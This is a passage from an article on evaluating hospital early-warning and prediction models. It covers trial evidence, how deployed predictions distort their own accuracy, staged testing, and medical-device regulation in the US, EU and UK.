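The CONCERN early warning system has the most favourable result on deaths. It estimates how worried nurses are from what they write in the record and how often, and shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red icon. The model deliberately uses clinicians' suspicion so that doctors learn of the nurses' concern. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in 74 hospital units with 60,893 patient stays. After adjustment, the rate of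 death was 36% lower with CONCERN. NEJM Journal Watch estimates that the system avoids one death for every 250 patients.

The way the trial counted deaths could exaggerate this benefit. The analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so it left out deaths after an unplanned transfer to intensive care. These transfers were 25% more frequent with CONCERN, so the analysis may have missed more deaths in that group. The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any serious event. If the icon prompted earlier conversations about these orders, the trial would have excluded more dying patients from the CONCERN group. Total deaths among everyone admitted to each group of units would be a more reliable measure.

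SCREEN took place in five Saudi hospitals. The alert ran silently on every ward at first, and groups of wards then switched to visible alerts in random order, a design called a stepped wedge. Critical Care Reviews summarizes the results for 60,055 admissions. Death rates were almost identical before adjustment, but the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts after adjustment for time and other factors. Adjustment was necessary because visible alerts came later in the pandemic, when 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% under silent alerts, so the estimated benefit depends on the statistical model being right. New dialysis and infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can cause, were more common with visible alerts.

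Clinicians' opinions of a system can be a poor guide to its effects on care. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial of a septic shock alert in four children's emergency departments. Staff found the alert valuable and unobtrusive and still used it six months later, but it made no difference to treatment times or to how many children went into shock.

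The ECG trial covered 22,641 patients of 120 primary care teams. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that the model helped doctors find weak hearts in more patients without a significant increase in heart ultrasound scans. The trial measured diagnoses, not whether those patients then lived longer or felt better.

Findings on alerts for acute kidney injury can depend heavily on study design. Seven of ten non-randomized studies reported better outcomes for patients, while the first three randomized trials were less favourable, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*. One of these trials tested alerts in more than 6,000 patients at six Yale-affiliated hospitals and found no overall benefit. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without,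 Physician's Weekly reports. This is a subgroup result and may be partly due to chance. But *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* pooled the research and found that alerts were associated with more dialysis and no clear reduction in deaths.

There are still few trials of machine-learning systems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of emergency department models had measured effects on care or patients. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, found ten suitable evaluations related to nursing. Some reported fewer deaths or faster work, but several of the controlled comparisons found no detectable effect or gave imprecise estimates.

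### When a prediction changes its own outcome

A good model can appear less accurate when its alerts help prevent the events it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would have a cardiac arrest, as would 18 of the other 900. The hospital then turns on the alerts, and early treatment prevents half of the arrests among flagged patients, leaving 20.

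| | Alerts hidden | Alerts in use |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Arrests among 900 other patients | 18 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% |

Every patient's risk without treatment is the same as before, but both measures have fallen. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will learn that patients like the 100 have a 20% risk. With an alarm threshold of 30%, the new model will not flag them, the early treatment will stop, and the 20 arrests it had been preventing will happen.

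Walker and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring accuracy only in the usual-care group. Once a system is in routine use, a hospital could withhold alerts from a small random group, but this is hard to justify if the alerts are known to save lives. The hospital can at least record who received an alert and what treatment followed, so that developers can account for the treatment when they retrain the model. This correction fails if doctors chose the treatment for reasons missing from the record.

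A harmful prediction can also make a bad model look good. Suppose a model predicts death for 20 patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest, and 8 of them would survive with continued treatment. Doctors trust the prediction and withdraw life support from all 20, who die. The model was right about only 12 of them (60%), but its recorded accuracy is 100%. Retraining on these patients would make the next model predict death for similar patients with even higher probability, and checks on accuracy and calibration would both look excellent.

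Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that a model can harm patients and still rank them well after deployment. Testing on old records does not solve the problem, because doctors may have withdrawn treatment from similar patients before the model existed. A study gives better evidence if it keeps the prediction hidden and continues treatment for a fixed time, although doctors and families will not always agree to continue.

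### A sequence of tests

No single test measures both a model's accuracy and its effects on care. Hospitals can arrange the tests so that patients face little risk until earlier tests have given good results.

| Test | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on old records | Accuracy, calibration and net benefit on known outcomes | Whether the live data match the old data |
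| Silent deployment | Accuracy on live data, and the number and timing of alerts | How clinicians respond |
| Limited use on a few wards | Workload, misunderstandings and obvious dangers | Whether outcomes improve |
| Randomized trial | The average effect on care and patients | Effects elsewhere, later or with another workflow |
| Monitoring | Failed data feeds, changed inputs and falling response rates | Whether patients would do better without the system |

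A silent run should use the alert rules intended for live use, since a model that seems accurate per patient may still send 50 messages a night. Silent alerts also give later tests a fair comparison group. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients that compared units where staff received alerts with units where the system created alerts but did not send them. This is better than comparing answered with unanswered alerts, but the study was not randomized, so the units could have differed in other ways.

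Using an AI system on a limited scale is meant to reveal practical faults. RWJBarnabas began using Epic's predictive index at one hospital in May 2023 and later added three hospitals whose response teams were staffed differently, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. Doctors' comments during this phase led to formal guidelines on using the index. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this stage, covers how a system fits into clinical work and how people use it.

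Trials that measure deaths have to be large because deaths are uncommon on ordinary wards. The SCREEN team calculated that it needed 65,250 patients to detect a fall in deaths from 3.13% to 2.46%. A trial can measure treatment times with far fewer patients, but faster treatment does not guarantee better outcomes. A hospital that already uses a fixed threshold can run a cheaper regression discontinuity study, such as *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*.

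A trial tests the model together with its threshold, the people who receive its output and the action they take. Kosmidis and colleagues describe this whole package as the intervention. A hospital that copies the software from New Jersey without a team free to answer the calls cannot expect the same result. A successful trial also does not cover later versions of the model, so a retrained version must repeat at least the retrospective and silent testing.

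### What American law requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
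- It supports a health professional's decisions about a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

A fusion model that reads X-rays or ECG waveforms fails the first condition. A sepsis alarm based on the patient's record may fail the last, because staff have no time to review its reasoning. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis as examples of devices. In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation, but kept urgency as a reason for review.

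Hospitals used the original Epic sepsis alarm without FDA clearance, and the agency authorized its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore, only in April 2024. Even FDA review seldom involves a trial of patient outcomes. Most AI devices reach the market after the maker shows they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Under guidance from December 2024, makers can get advance approval for a plan of future changes, including how they will retrain and test the model, and then make those changes without a new application.

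A separate 2024 rule, HTI-1, required makers of federally certified record systems to give users 31 kinds of information about each predictive model they supply, starting in January 2025. The list included the model's intended use, its training data and any tests of validity and fairness. The rule set no minimum accuracy, and a maker could state that it had no external validation to report. In December 2025, the responsible federal office proposed dropping these requirements in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, and HIT Consultant has since reported that the rule is final. A hospital that wants this information would be wise to require it in the purchase contract.

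Since May 2025, a civil rights regulation has required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It does not require a general test of accuracy.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Most such software belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. Devices certified under the older rules can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, if the maker meets certain conditions.

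The AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need this independent assessment. Makers will have to manage the quality of training data, keep logs, test accuracy and design for human oversight. Hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its use and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start in August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until August 2028. Until they apply, the device regulation is the main safeguard.

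The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which let makers certify some decision-support software themselves as low-risk. Ministers have long planned to move much of this software into higher risk classes. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025, and that September the MHRA set up a commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

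England's health service also has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 requires the maker to analyse hazards, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organization that installs the system, under a clinician responsible for safety. DCB0160 covers problems the maker cannot see, such as an alert that goes to a phone nobody carries at night.

### Models that escape review

Models that a hospital builds for its own patients get the least outside attention. The FDA has generally concentrated on products for sale. In the EU, a hospital can make and use its own device without independent certification if it documents the device, has a quality system and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The exemption ends if the hospital passes the device to another institution.

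Software for purely administrative tasks, such as forecasting bed demand or missed appointments, usually falls outside medical device law, but it can still affect care. If a model predicts that poorer patients will miss appointments and the clinic double-books their slots, those patients will wait longer or get less time with a doctor.

A doctor might also use a general language model that no one has reviewed for medical use, for example to summarize a long record. Its maker may not have intended it for that use, so the hospital's own rules would be the only check.

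### What the guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item reporting checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers state where the data came from, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing values and why the sample was large enough. They also report the model's performance with its uncertainty, any differences between patient groups, and whether others can obtain the data and code. The checklist covers only what the report contains, so a study can satisfy every item even if its model is useless.

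PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in 2025, is a tool for judging whether a study can be trusted. Its 16 questions on model development and 18 on evaluation cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. One question is, in effect, whether every predictor would be available when the model is used. Checking this would expose the billing codes and lengths of stay that leaked into earlier models. Reviewers also judge whether the study fits the intended patients and setting, because a study with a low risk of bias can still provide little evidence about a small rural hospital.

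Both guidelines concern prediction. CONSORT-AI covers reports of randomized trials, and its checklist includes how people used the system's output. Journals and buyers can require adherence to any of these guidelines, but none is a legal condition for deploying a model.

### How many hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of these hospitals got them from the company that made their record system. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these tests. A federal report on the 2024 survey found that 82% of users tested for accuracy and 74% for bias. Both surveys relied on hospitals' own reports, and a "test" could range from a full validation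 to a brief look at the vendor's dashboard.

Some people argue that compulsory local testing would burden small hospitals most. These hospitals have few data scientists, and many might give up a useful model because they could not afford to test it. They also have few cases. A hospital needs roughly 100 patients with the outcome to measure a model's sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points. A hospital that treats two cases of sepsis a month would need about four years, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

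Those who favour testing reply that small hospitals have the most reason to check, because developers rarely train models on their patients. Several hospitals can also pool their cases, a regional centre can run the analysis, and vendors can supply the software, as Epic did when it released free validation tools in 2024. However, a good average across the pooled cases can hide poor performance at one site, so pooling does not fully answer the objection about small numbers.

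Some checks require no outcome data and little expertise. A nurse and a member of the IT staff can compare the model's inputs with the charts of 20 recent patients, then record how many alerts arrived, who received them and how long each waited for an answer. This would reveal a missing laboratory feed or an unread inbox within days, but not whether the alerts save lives. The vendor could pay to find that out and spread the cost over hundreds of hospitals.
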